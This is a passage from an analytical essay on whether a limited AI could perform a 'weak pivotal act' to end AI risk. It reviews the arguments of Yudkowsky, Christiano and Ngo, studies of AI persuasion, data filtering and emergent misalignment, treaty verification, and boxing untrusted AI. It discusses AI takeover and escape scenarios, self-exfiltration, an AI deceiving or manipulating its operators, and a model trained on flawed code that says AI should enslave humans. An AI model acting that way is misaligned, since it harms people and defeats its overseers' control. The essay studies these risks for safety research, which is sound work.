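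Carlsmith also expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of top-level alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. So the ability to do the research should arrive no later than the ability to take over. For a weak pivotal act, it must arrive early enough for the research to be finished before AIs are able to take over. Carlsmith's argument doesn't show that there will be enough time for this, and his plan doesn't require it if the AIs doing the research are trustworthy.

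### Speeding up both kinds of research

An AI that can do alignment research can probably also help build stronger AI. Leike accepted this as one of the main drawbacks of his plan. The daily work is similar in both fields, and he expected AI research to become automated around the same time anyway.

Speeding up both equally doesn't help. Suppose that, at the present pace, dangerous AI is five years away and alignment needs ten more years of research. Without any AI help, people would run out of time with half the work done. If AI made both ten times faster, the danger would arrive in six months, and half the alignment work would still be undone. In general, if *A* is the number of years of alignment work left, *C* is the number of years until dangerous AI, and AI speeds up the two by factors of *a* and *c*, alignment is finished first only if

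a / c > A / C

In this example, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as it sped up everything else.

There is some reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities research has plenty of scores to improve, and the agents of 2026 do best on tasks of that kind. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that companies can also try again if an attempt to build a better model fails. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may progress more slowly because the most important failures may show up only in tasks lasting days, which makes each experiment expensive.

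Carlsmith replies that companies already spend so much on making AI more capable that safety researchers add little to the pace. He thinks these researchers should focus on using AI for alignment research as soon as it is good enough. He also favours slowing the development of stronger systems, which would reduce *c* directly. At least one person in charge of such research, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, now wants a slowdown too. In the same week that OpenAI announced its research intern, he warned that faster progress was creating new dangers. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

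### If alignment were solved

If the plan works and a company publishes a reliable method for making any AI do what its builders intend, that would remove one cause of catastrophe but would not be sufficient to end the danger. Careful laboratories would adopt the method, but a less careful one might skip it because it adds three months to each project, or might make a mistake in applying it. Someone else might apply it perfectly to an AI they intend to use for harm.

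How much an alignment method achieves depends partly on how it affects the cost and usefulness of AI systems. If aligned systems were also cheaper and more useful, almost everyone would want the method, leaving only malicious and incompetent builders to deal with. If the method made systems slower or less profitable, many more builders would have a reason not to use it.

The company could instead use its method to build an aligned superintelligence and have that system prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. This would be enough if it worked and the company was far enough ahead of its rivals. A very strong AI would then carry out the last and most drastic part of the act, which Yudkowsky's denial that weak pivotal acts exist doesn't cover. The weak AI would have made that system trustworthy. Whether it deserves credit for the whole act is partly a matter of definition, but relying on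 a superintelligence also makes a practical difference, because the company would have to be willing to use it this way and everyone else would have to live with the result. An early critique of OpenAI's alignment plans noted that they included no step for getting out of the acute risk period.

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith recommends using AI labour broadly to make the world safer from AI, and doesn't claim that alignment research would be enough on its own. AI could also help to forecast risks, strengthen computer security and design chips whose use is easier to monitor. He thinks automated alignment research would be valuable even if it failed to solve the problem, because it might produce convincing evidence that the next generation of systems was dangerous. Governments and companies would still have to act on that evidence.

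## The case that limited AI need not act alone

The proposals so far rely on one AI system, or one line of research, to end the danger. Christiano thinks this is the wrong requirement. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that several contributions could together greatly reduce the risk without any of them being decisive. AI systems could advance alignment research, convincingly demonstrate how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and use up the "free energy" that such an AI would need to grow explosively, meaning opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as profitable trades or badly secured computers. If other AI systems have already made the trades and secured the computers, an unaligned AI has less to exploit.

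Christiano also expects that by the time any AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems will have either killed people in more ordinary ways or radically advanced human research. In the second case, a dangerous new AI would face companies and governments that already had tools nearly as good as its own.

He is writing about *aligned* AI systems, though, and doesn't claim that passively safe ones would be enough. His objection doesn't refute point 7 but makes it less important, because nobody would need a weak pivotal act if many partial measures could together end the danger.

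Critch, who accepts point 7, imagines such a joint effort in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices physically shuts down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution built all of it, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, made or installed a part. He asks readers to assume the result would be enough, because his subject is how people might bring it about.

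Yudkowsky replied by asking what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AIs had rewritten all the software so that nobody could break into it, even through flaws in the hardware. This is the right question about what AI the plan needs. Sharing a project among many institutions spreads the work and the authority, but if one part needs a dangerously capable AI, somebody still has to build that AI.

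### How partial measures add up

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% a year. Humanity then has about an 11% chance of getting through ten years. A measure that halves the annual risk raises this to 35%, which is still terrible. Four such measures, each halving the risk the others leave, would cut the annual risk to 1.25% and raise the chance of getting through the decade to 88%, even though none of them would count as pivotal by itself.

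This works only if the measures affect everyone. Suppose that half the original risk comes from builders who evade all four measures. Those builders still pose a 10% risk each year, so the chance of getting through the decade can't exceed 35%, however well the measures work on everyone else. Determined holdouts are therefore as much of a problem for a collective effort as for a single act.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists many ways AI could contribute, including treaty verification, computer security and forecasting. It doesn't claim that any of these would end the danger, but it argues that getting a tool a few months earlier could matter a great deal if that means the tool arrives before the threat it protects against. It also points out that one group can build a helpful tool on its own, while delaying a harmful one may take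 wide agreement.

### Verifying a limit on AI training

Governments that would accept a limit on AI training may refuse to sign one because they can't tell whether their rivals would comply. Forethought suggests that AI systems could improve monitoring or act as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. An AI inspector could study a company's code and report only whether the company had complied, and the two sides could then delete the inspector. A human inspector would remember the code, so this idea might meet the condition that a weak pivotal act must require an AI.

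Much of verification doesn't need one, however. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are genuine and within the rules, and they have to establish that nobody is using chips in secret. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features built into the chips;
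- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

The last three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. The others will probably be possible to evade until engineers have done much more work on them.

If each method had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, the three that rely on people would together expose it seven times in eight, and all six would expose it 63 times in 64. These figures hold only if the methods fail independently, but a small team of loyal staff might defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

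Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise found that most of the technical methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think an AI that both sides trusted to evaluate each other's models would be very useful, but that it depends on favourable developments in AI. Each government would have to be sure that the AI had no hidden loyalty to the other, which is difficult to establish even for a weak system.

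They also suggested designing AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate an agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems with a few years of work, but might be as hard as alignment itself for future systems. For this task, at least, limited AI would be more suitable than powerful AI.

Some of the technical work has since moved forward without advanced AI. Scher and Thiergart expected it would be hard to tell from power consumption what a determined state was doing with its chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in what the operator declares to be inference (running finished models). Over a long training run, a statistical test catches most violations within a day. The result applies to synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, and only to data centres where inspectors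 have installed a meter.

Research is harder to police than training. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research that leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. Inspectors would have to rely more on information from people. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since it lets its inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.

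If limited AI made all these methods much better, it would expose holdouts, and governments might sign an agreement they would otherwise have refused. But exposing a secret project doesn't shut it down. Some government would still have to use economic pressure or force, and it would need the will to do so.

### Strengthening defences

Better defences reduce the damage a dangerous AI can do, so they could help even if some builders refuse to stop. Forethought suggests using AI to improve information security, which would make it harder to steal powerful models and harder for a rogue model to copy itself out of a laboratory. It also suggests AI systems that would keep people from making new pandemic viruses and detect outbreaks early enough to contain them.

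The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the usual problem with defence, which is that defenders must protect many weak points while an attacker needs to get through only one. If each of 1,000 weak points has a 99.9% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37%.

The post describes a hope of defending the world with aligned AI that could itself take over the world. That might work, but such a system isn't weak in the sense of point 7. A weak AI is more likely to succeed if it repairs software and protects laboratories before any very capable attacker exists. Even then, the repairs would have to hold against attackers that kept getting stronger, and nobody could test the repairs against the strongest one in advance.

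Two commenters on Critch's post disagreed about how strong the defending AI would have to be. One argued that engineers can already build computers that are effectively impossible to hack, without any superhuman AI, as long as the computers do a fixed job, accept very little input and run code that nobody can change. The other replied that a system for detecting rogue AI couldn't meet these conditions, because it would have to process huge amounts of complicated data and receive regular updates. If both are right, people could secure the switch that shuts down a rogue AI but not the detector that triggers it.

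A more pessimistic reply is that defences would not hold for long even if everyone's AI were aligned. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that without a pivotal act, AGI will spread to many groups and soon become able to improve itself. The groups would then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking although all would be better off at peace. They would play it only once, because a group could secretly build up its abilities at an exponential rate, and whoever attacked first would probably win. The post's author later decided that the first groups to control AGI would probably foresee this and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

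This argument assumes that attack beats defence and that nobody notices the build-up. Limited AI might make both less likely. If inspectors could find large amounts of hidden computing power, for example, a group preparing in secret would risk discovery before it was ready. Defence therefore depends partly on the monitoring that a treaty would require.

### Persuasion and better judgement

Yudkowsky gave GPT-4 arguing on Twitter as an example of a safe act that would stop nobody. Researchers have since measured how well AI persuades people and found that it does better than many would have guessed.

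Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give away some of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift to Save the Children by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

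The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent about eight more hours practising against it.

The effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

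These results show that AI can change minds, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, but not that changing minds would stop anyone from building dangerous AI. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and no one tried to persuade an executive to give up a profitable project. Still, a small shift in opinion just before a vote on a treaty might be enough to pass it, and the treaty would remain in force after the shift faded.

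But the people who want to keep building advanced AI can use the same AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. A persuasive chatbot therefore gives no advantage to the side that is right, and may not improve public judgement.

Forethought's proposals for improving judgement depend more on accuracy. They include AI fact-checkers, and AI forecasters with track records good enough that rival parties would trust the same predictions. Such a forecaster might do what Christiano hopes for and convince officials that unaligned AI is dangerous. This would help if governments are racing because they disagree about the risk, but much less if they agree it is real and would still rather take it than let a rival get ahead.

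The persuasion experiments also bear on how safe a limited AI would be. Yudkowsky expected any AI capable of a pivotal act to be very good at manipulating people too. Christiano disagreed. He thought AI might surpass people at research or at persuasion first, and leaned very weakly towards research. So far persuasion seems to be ahead, at least in text, since AI agents were still failing at open-ended research in 2026. A simple limit on speed and length removed the AI's advantage over the best-prepared debaters, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same limit would slow down many of the jobs people want AI to do.

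### A halt that needs no advanced AI

MIRI now argues for an international halt, which could begin with existing technology. Barnett (2026), a MIRI researcher, sets out one version in *The Closing Window*. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the few factories that make nearly all the advanced ones. They would also restrict research that makes the limit easier to evade and let other countries verify all of these measures. If nobody trusted the monitoring, states could as a last resort switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it.

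Much of this has precedents in arms control. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows language from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which each side monitors the other with satellites and similar means, and neither may interfere with that monitoring.

If governments can do this now, people don't need an AI to hold off the danger, so the condition that "people cannot already do it" is not met. An AI that helped with the inspections or translated at the talks would not have performed a weak pivotal act. This is good news for anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive, because the best answer to point 7 may be that nobody has to find a counterexample.

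Whether governments "can" do it depends on what is stopping them. They have most of the physical means but have not agreed to use them. If the only obstacle is that they can't check on each other, better verification could be enough, and limited AI might help provide it. But an AI inspector won't create the political will to agree if governments are holding back because they want to win. Christiano accepts that restricting powerful computers through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving overall.

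A call to slow down, such as the one from OpenAI's chief scientist, shows that some people in the AI race don't want to go at full speed. But it doesn't commit any rival to stopping or let outsiders check whether a rival has stopped.

Waiting for better AI tools could also make a halt harder. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the lower rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 in three years. At the higher rate, one chip would be more than enough. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, other countries may never be able to confirm that every copy is gone, and a few chips may be enough to run it.

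Barnett counts an AI as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a directly harmful one, even if it could do little harm by itself. An AI that automated alignment research would probably meet this definition, because the same skills would help to build stronger systems. His plan assumes that today's AI systems are not yet dangerous in this sense, so it would let people keep running them during the halt, including for verification, defence and forecasting. That assumption became harder to defend a month after his paper, when OpenAI announced its automated research intern.

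## Whether one great skill can come without general capability

Unless governments halt AI development, a weak pivotal act probably requires a system that is brilliant at one kind of work but couldn't take over the world. Is there a task that would end the danger, where the first AI able to do it could lack the skills needed for a takeover?

One such task would be enough, so showing that most important tasks need a dangerous system doesn't settle the question. Later systems could also be far more capable without changing the answer, because somebody could already have used the first system to do the task. Yudkowsky also cares about which kind of system comes first. He told Ngo in 2021 that people could build almost any kind of mind on purpose if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without the textbook, he expects the methods people actually use to produce the dangerous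 kind.

### Red cars and blue cars

Point 8 of *AGI Ruin* compares a narrow AI to a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Nobody can build such a system, because any method of driving a red car also works for a blue one. The system may never have driven a blue car, but it could do so the first time someone asked. Its builders might train it to refuse, but its safety would then depend on alignment rather than on a lack of ability.

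This is true of cars because paint makes no difference to driving. Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that designing a machine and taking over the world are nearly as similar. He argues that both are search problems. The AI considers possible actions, predicts their results, scores those results and picks an action with a high score. If someone changes the scoring, the same search will find actions that serve a different end.

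An AI might instead solve hard problems by following a huge number of rules. In the debate, Yudkowsky asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Even a simple goal such as getting food requires different behaviour in different places. If just 20 yes-or-no facts about a situation matter, a complete rulebook needs more than a million entries. A hunter-gatherer doesn't need the rulebook because he can predict the consequences of his actions. Yudkowsky therefore expects that training an AI on hard enough problems will produce something that searches.

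Yudkowsky also pointed out that human brains have a region for vision and none for designing cars, but people still design cars. He had used this example years earlier in arguing against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many subjects. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was simpler in design and generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued.

The forum post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends a more extreme version of this view, in which general intelligence is all or nothing. A computer language that can express every possible computation differs in kind from one that falls just short, and the post argues that a mind likewise either has or lacks the ability to work out how to act in any environment. It adds that every step of such reasoning aims at some outcome and could be aimed at another, and concludes that you "can't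 have a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer."

The theory also predicts that research assistants short of general intelligence won't produce useful results. The agents that Chen and colleagues ran in 2026 count against this, since they found useful fixes for alignment failures while similar agents were still failing at open-ended research. A defender could reconcile this with the theory by answering that the agents already contain a weak general reasoner. The post allows for this possibility, but also says that such a reasoner would be hard to recognise from outside, so this answer makes the theory very difficult to test.

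### Ngo's replies

Ngo thought that humans are a misleading example. Evolution shaped them to gain power, as he had argued about Einstein. Genes also can't pass on what parents have learned, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours flexible minds that act for themselves. An AI doesn't have to stay alive, and it can absorb what people already know and spend its training on mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted these differences but didn't think they removed the connection between solving problems and pursuing goals.

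Yudkowsky had warned that people overestimate how easily such abilities can be separated. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would expect any mind that could see to hear as well. So ignorance of how intelligence works doesn't clearly support either man's view.

Ngo suggested more specifically that an AI could have only a little ability to plan. If its builders trained it on experiments lasting a few hours or days, it might become very good at understanding the data but lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of planning matters less than the machinery behind it. He said that someone in the 16th century who could make one mRNA vaccine could probably make a million. He also recalled a language model that had trained on passages of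 about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) but could handle passages of about 4,000.

The long runs by research agents in 2026 show that the limit Ngo described has not held. This doesn't prove that long-term planning develops without anyone aiming for it, because companies wanted it and spent heavily to get it. But a system would now lose track of its task after a few hours only if somebody had deliberately kept it that limited.

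By the end of their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about which great skills could be safe. Yudkowsky accepted that a theorem-prover could be harmless, as in his story of the aliens. Science worried him more because people have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form theories about the real world, and it usually has to plan experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run wouldn't have to plan experiments. Yudkowsky thought it might be less dangerous than an active scientist, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that needed only this kind of analysis.

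### How goal-directed the first system has to be

In a later online discussion, Ngo objected to a common way of arguing that a task is dangerous, which is to imagine giving it to an extremely capable agent and describe the terrible things the agent might do. One commenter, for example, imagined that a powerful general AI told to become the best at chess might seize resources and kill its opponents. Ngo replied that such an agent would probably do undesirable things with almost any task, so we can learn little about the task itself from the example. He wanted to know how goal-directed the *first* AI able to do the task would be.

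Winning at chess did not require a ruthless general AI, because a much simpler program did it first. Ngo also observed that humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann Hypothesis. Human intelligence is general, but it is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. He hoped for AI systems with the opposite imbalance, which would be much better at science than at taking over the world, though they might not look narrow by present standards.

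Another commenter suggested that people might have failed to solve the Riemann Hypothesis because few were trying. A fairer test would compare a history in which mathematics was humanity's main goal with one in which conquest was. This objection weakens Ngo's example but may help his case. If it is right, the order in which abilities appear depends partly on what a species works at, and developers choose what their systems practise.

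The best reply to Ngo used the example of starting a billion-dollar company. A special-purpose program might do it by playing the stock market very well. But if the company had to sell a real product in a competitive industry, the AI would have to outwit its competitors, and an AI that could do that would be close to outwitting people in general. This argument is plausible, but it applies only to tasks that involve opponents. Designing a brain scanner is extremely hard, yet it involves no opponent who adapts to the designer's plans.

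Another participant in the discussion distinguished an AI that only looks for a design that would work *if people built it* from one that also tries to get people to build it, for example by lying to the analyst who reads its reports. Only the second AI has a reason to manipulate anyone, so builders would like a system that scores designs purely on whether they would work. But builders choose what to reward during training, and they can't yet inspect the trained system to see what it is trying to do. If the system understands people well enough to manipulate them, builders have to trust that it learned the right goal.

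### What AlphaZero and AlphaFold show

People who think an AI can have one great skill without general capability may be claiming that such a system is possible, that it is easy enough to build that a project could finish it before a rival built a dangerous general one, or that developers will choose to build it. Most of the evidence bears on only one or two of these three claims.

In 2017 the Google laboratory DeepMind showed that a program can be highly skilled at games without being generally capable. Its program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and according to Yudkowsky it passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day. He uses it to show that AI needn't stop at the human level. It also shows that goal-directed search can be superhuman and harmless. AlphaZero chooses moves for their consequences, but it can represent only the board.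 If someone reversed its goal, it would try to lose at chess, but it still couldn't try to seize the computer it runs on.

DeepMind used a general method to train a new network for each game, but each trained system was narrow, and the chess player couldn't play Go. This is an important exception to the argument about red and blue cars, because a search can be redirected only towards things the system can model. When talking to Ngo, Yudkowsky described a similar system as a possible halfway point, an AI that reasons about causes and effects only within one subject that its programmers laid out in advance.

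AlphaZero had the exact rules of its games and could practice without its mistakes doing any harm. A pivotal project would have neither advantage, since nobody can write down the complete rules of a living brain or a molecular factory.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, worked without exact rules. It predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of units that make up the protein, and it learned to do so from shapes that scientists had measured over decades. Yudkowsky recalls in point 2 that critics used to ask whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without planet-sized computers, and says he hears this less often now. He means this as a warning not to underestimate superintelligence. But AlphaFold 2 makes these predictions without having plans or goals, which suggests that people are bad at guessing which tasks need general intelligence.

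That is encouraging for supporters of narrow systems, but predicting protein shapes is far from enough to end the danger from advanced AI. AlphaFold did not stop anyone from building AI, and it would be only one of many tools needed to design a molecular factory. The designer would also have to decide what the factory should do, choose the parts, find a way to assemble them and diagnose failed attempts. There is no archive of working molecular factories for an AI to learn from.

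More recent specialised models have moved from prediction towards design. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, used models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Training on DNA, without politics or computer security, was enough for the models to help make something new that works. But the researchers started from a well-studied virus, screened the designs and did all the laboratory work. The new viruses were also much more like natural ones than a brain scanner would be like any existing machine.

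Even a narrow system may need precautions against misuse. To guard against it, the developers of Evo 2, one of the models in this family, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data.

### When general models catch up

Mathematics competitions give some evidence on both sides. In July 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems together achieved a silver-medal score on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. One forum writer had assumed that doing this well would require something like real general intelligence, and was surprised by how narrow the systems were. He concluded that the first system to do one thing is often not the first to do another.

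A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores, reading the problems in ordinary English and finishing within the contest's time limit. Something similar happened in programming. OpenAI had built a version of its o1 model with special training and hand-made strategies for the International Olympiad in Informatics. Its later general model o3 did better on the same contest without them.

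The 2024 result still shows that a narrow system can reach a high level of skill before a general one does. The narrow system came close to gold first, though general models overtook it after only a year. If the same thing happened with a pivotal task, the narrow system's owners would have about a year to build the technology and use it.

In the position paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) predict that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They argue that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should do better than one that spreads itself over many. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

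The theorem is true but doesn't help much here, because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. The problems people care about share a lot of structure, so a system that learns to write programs may also get better at mathematics. The AI they recommend could specialise in any task and quickly learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, which presumably includes persuasion and strategy. That isn't narrow enough for a weak pivotal act, which needs a system that can't learn the dangerous tasks.

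Tests of general models also show that a model good at one skill is usually good at others. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the differences between language models across a set of standard tests. But nearly all of these models had learned from the same broad mixture of text, so the correlation doesn't show what a model trained on one subject could do. The correlation is imperfect even among general models, which are better at persuasion than at research.

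### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can train a system on nearly everything except dangerous material, rather than on one subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards. They removed biology text that might help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage.

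The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they used versions that were harder to game. The filtered models did no better than chance when the possible answers weren't shown side by side. Filtering caused no measurable loss of general knowledge and used less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

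O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after the main training. Someone determined could still continue the training, and the main obstacle would probably be finding good enough text.

Another of their tests matters more for point 8. When given a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models used it and did well. They lacked knowledge of the subject but could still reason about it, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones in Yudkowsky's comparison.

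Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep language models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. They filtered individual tokens out of the training data because a model can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, for instance, had picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. The filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology.

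The filter worked better on larger models, which is good news, since one might expect a larger model to need fewer remaining traces to recover what was filtered out. But Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a stand-in because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. A model of that size can't work out much medicine from biology, whereas an AI capable of inventing a brain scanner might work out a great deal that its builders had left out of its training data.

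These experiments show that builders can cheaply keep certain facts out of a small model. But a takeover would probably also require deception, persuasion and strategy, which people write about in novels, histories, news reports and arguments on the internet. Builders can remove 8% of the documents and still get a useful language model, but very little text would remain if they removed every document from which an AI could learn what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad subjects than on narrower kinds of behaviour. A model trained only on DNA avoids this difficulty, but it can't read a scientific paper or take instructions in English.

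Computer security is a hard case for a different reason. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it involves most of the work of finding one to exploit. The comparison with red and blue cars seems about right here, and no filter could remove one skill while leaving the other intact. A pivotal task that needs expert programming would therefore be a poor choice for a system that must not be able to escape.

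### When narrow training changes behaviour widely

Training a model on one narrow task can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans. The effect went away when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

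The training changed what GPT-4o was inclined to do without giving it new skill in politics or strategy, so the result doesn't show that abilities can't be separated, though people sometimes take it that way. AlphaFold has no opinions about humanity that such training could change. The result is more worrying for a Task AGI than for a passively safe system, which would remain safe even with a hostile disposition. It also suggests that builders can't adjust one part of a general model and assume that the rest will stay the same.

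O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than for changing dispositions. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency to be toxic or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge, and models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. This is a guess based on a few experiments, but if it is right, filtering will help make systems weaker in chosen subjects and do much less to make them well-intentioned.

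### What separation costs, and who would pay for it

A narrow system might be possible but arrive too late. Suppose that making an AI safe in this way multiplies the computing it needs by *k*, while better methods cut the computing needed for any given ability by a factor of *r* each year. A project with a fixed amount of computing would then be delayed by

ln *k* / ln *r* years

Barnett estimates that *r* is between 3 and 60. At the lower rate, the delay is about a month if separation adds 10% to the cost, and about two years if it multiplies the cost by ten. Two years is also as long as Yudkowsky thinks a few leading groups could be the only ones with AGI. At the higher rate, a tenfold cost means a delay of only about seven months, but rivals would also catch up faster.

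Filtering out one dangerous subject would take few resources by this standard. Nobody knows what *k* would be for a system that could invent a pivotal technology without understanding people, because nobody has built one.

Developers filter their data, but mostly for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information before training a language model, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Developers also face some pressure to filter less. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, points out that removing data conflicts with the trend towards training on more of it, and mentions anecdotal evidence that larger computing budgets favour looser filters. Mohri studied low-quality text, not dangerous subjects, but a company short of training data would feel the same pressure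 to keep both.

General models are also easier to sell. The same model can write software for a bank and answer a student's questions, so thousands of customers share its cost. AlphaFold was valuable enough for a company to build because many biologists wanted to know the shapes of proteins. A system for designing brain scanners might have only one serious use, and its builders would have to pay for it while their rivals earned money from general models.

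A pivotal act, however, doesn't need the whole industry to prefer narrow systems. A single well-funded project could choose to build a narrow system for one large task, whereas plans to replace general AI with bounded systems need nearly every developer to cooperate. The project would have to start early, because by the time general models made the work easy, the systems it was meant to prevent would already exist.

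## Whether people could check the output before using it

Builders who can't make a narrow system in time might use a general one without trusting it. They would ask it for a design, examine the design, and build from it only if they found nothing wrong. This might work because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A computer can multiply two 500-digit prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows how to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. If an untrusted AI supplied the primes, anyone could check them by multiplying, whatever the AI's goals were. The builders would still have to confine the AI while it worked, because checking its answer wouldn't stop it from doing harm before it gave one.

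### The air conditioner in the thirteenth century

In points 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people can't check an AI's pivotal output before using it, and he calls a checkable one "another form of pivotal weak act which does not exist." He reasons that an AI that is better than people at a subject considers options they don't think of, so they can't go through the possibilities themselves. Its output also has to act on the real world, which people don't understand well enough to foresee all of a plan's effects. And if people can't perform the act today, the plan must rely on something the AI has worked out and they haven't.

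In point 36, Yudkowsky argues against boxing a powerful AI. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw a correct design for an air conditioner wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. Similarly, because people understand their own minds poorly, an AI might influence its operators in ways they couldn't explain even if they saw its whole strategy.

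The example is convincing about reading a design but less so about testing one. If someone built the machine for him, the medieval reader could hold his hand in front of it and learn that it works, but he would be much less likely to learn what else it does. Air conditioners once used chlorofluorocarbons, gases that manufacturers liked because they were neither very poisonous nor flammable. Chemists realised only in 1974, after more than 40 years of use, that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

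It is often easy to check that a design does what people want, but hard to check that it doesn't also do something terrible. If someone finds a fatal flaw, they can point to it and others can quickly confirm it. There is usually no short way to show that a design has no such flaw, which is mainly what people need to know before they use an untrusted AI's design.

### A theorem-prover in a sealed box

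The best case for checking is the sealed theorem-prover, which Arbital calls the Provability Oracle. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* reaches this design through an imaginary conversation in which Alice, who wants an AI that only answers questions, keeps adding safeguards and Bob looks for ways around them.

| Alice's safeguard | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | If its goals are wrong, it may want to do something else |
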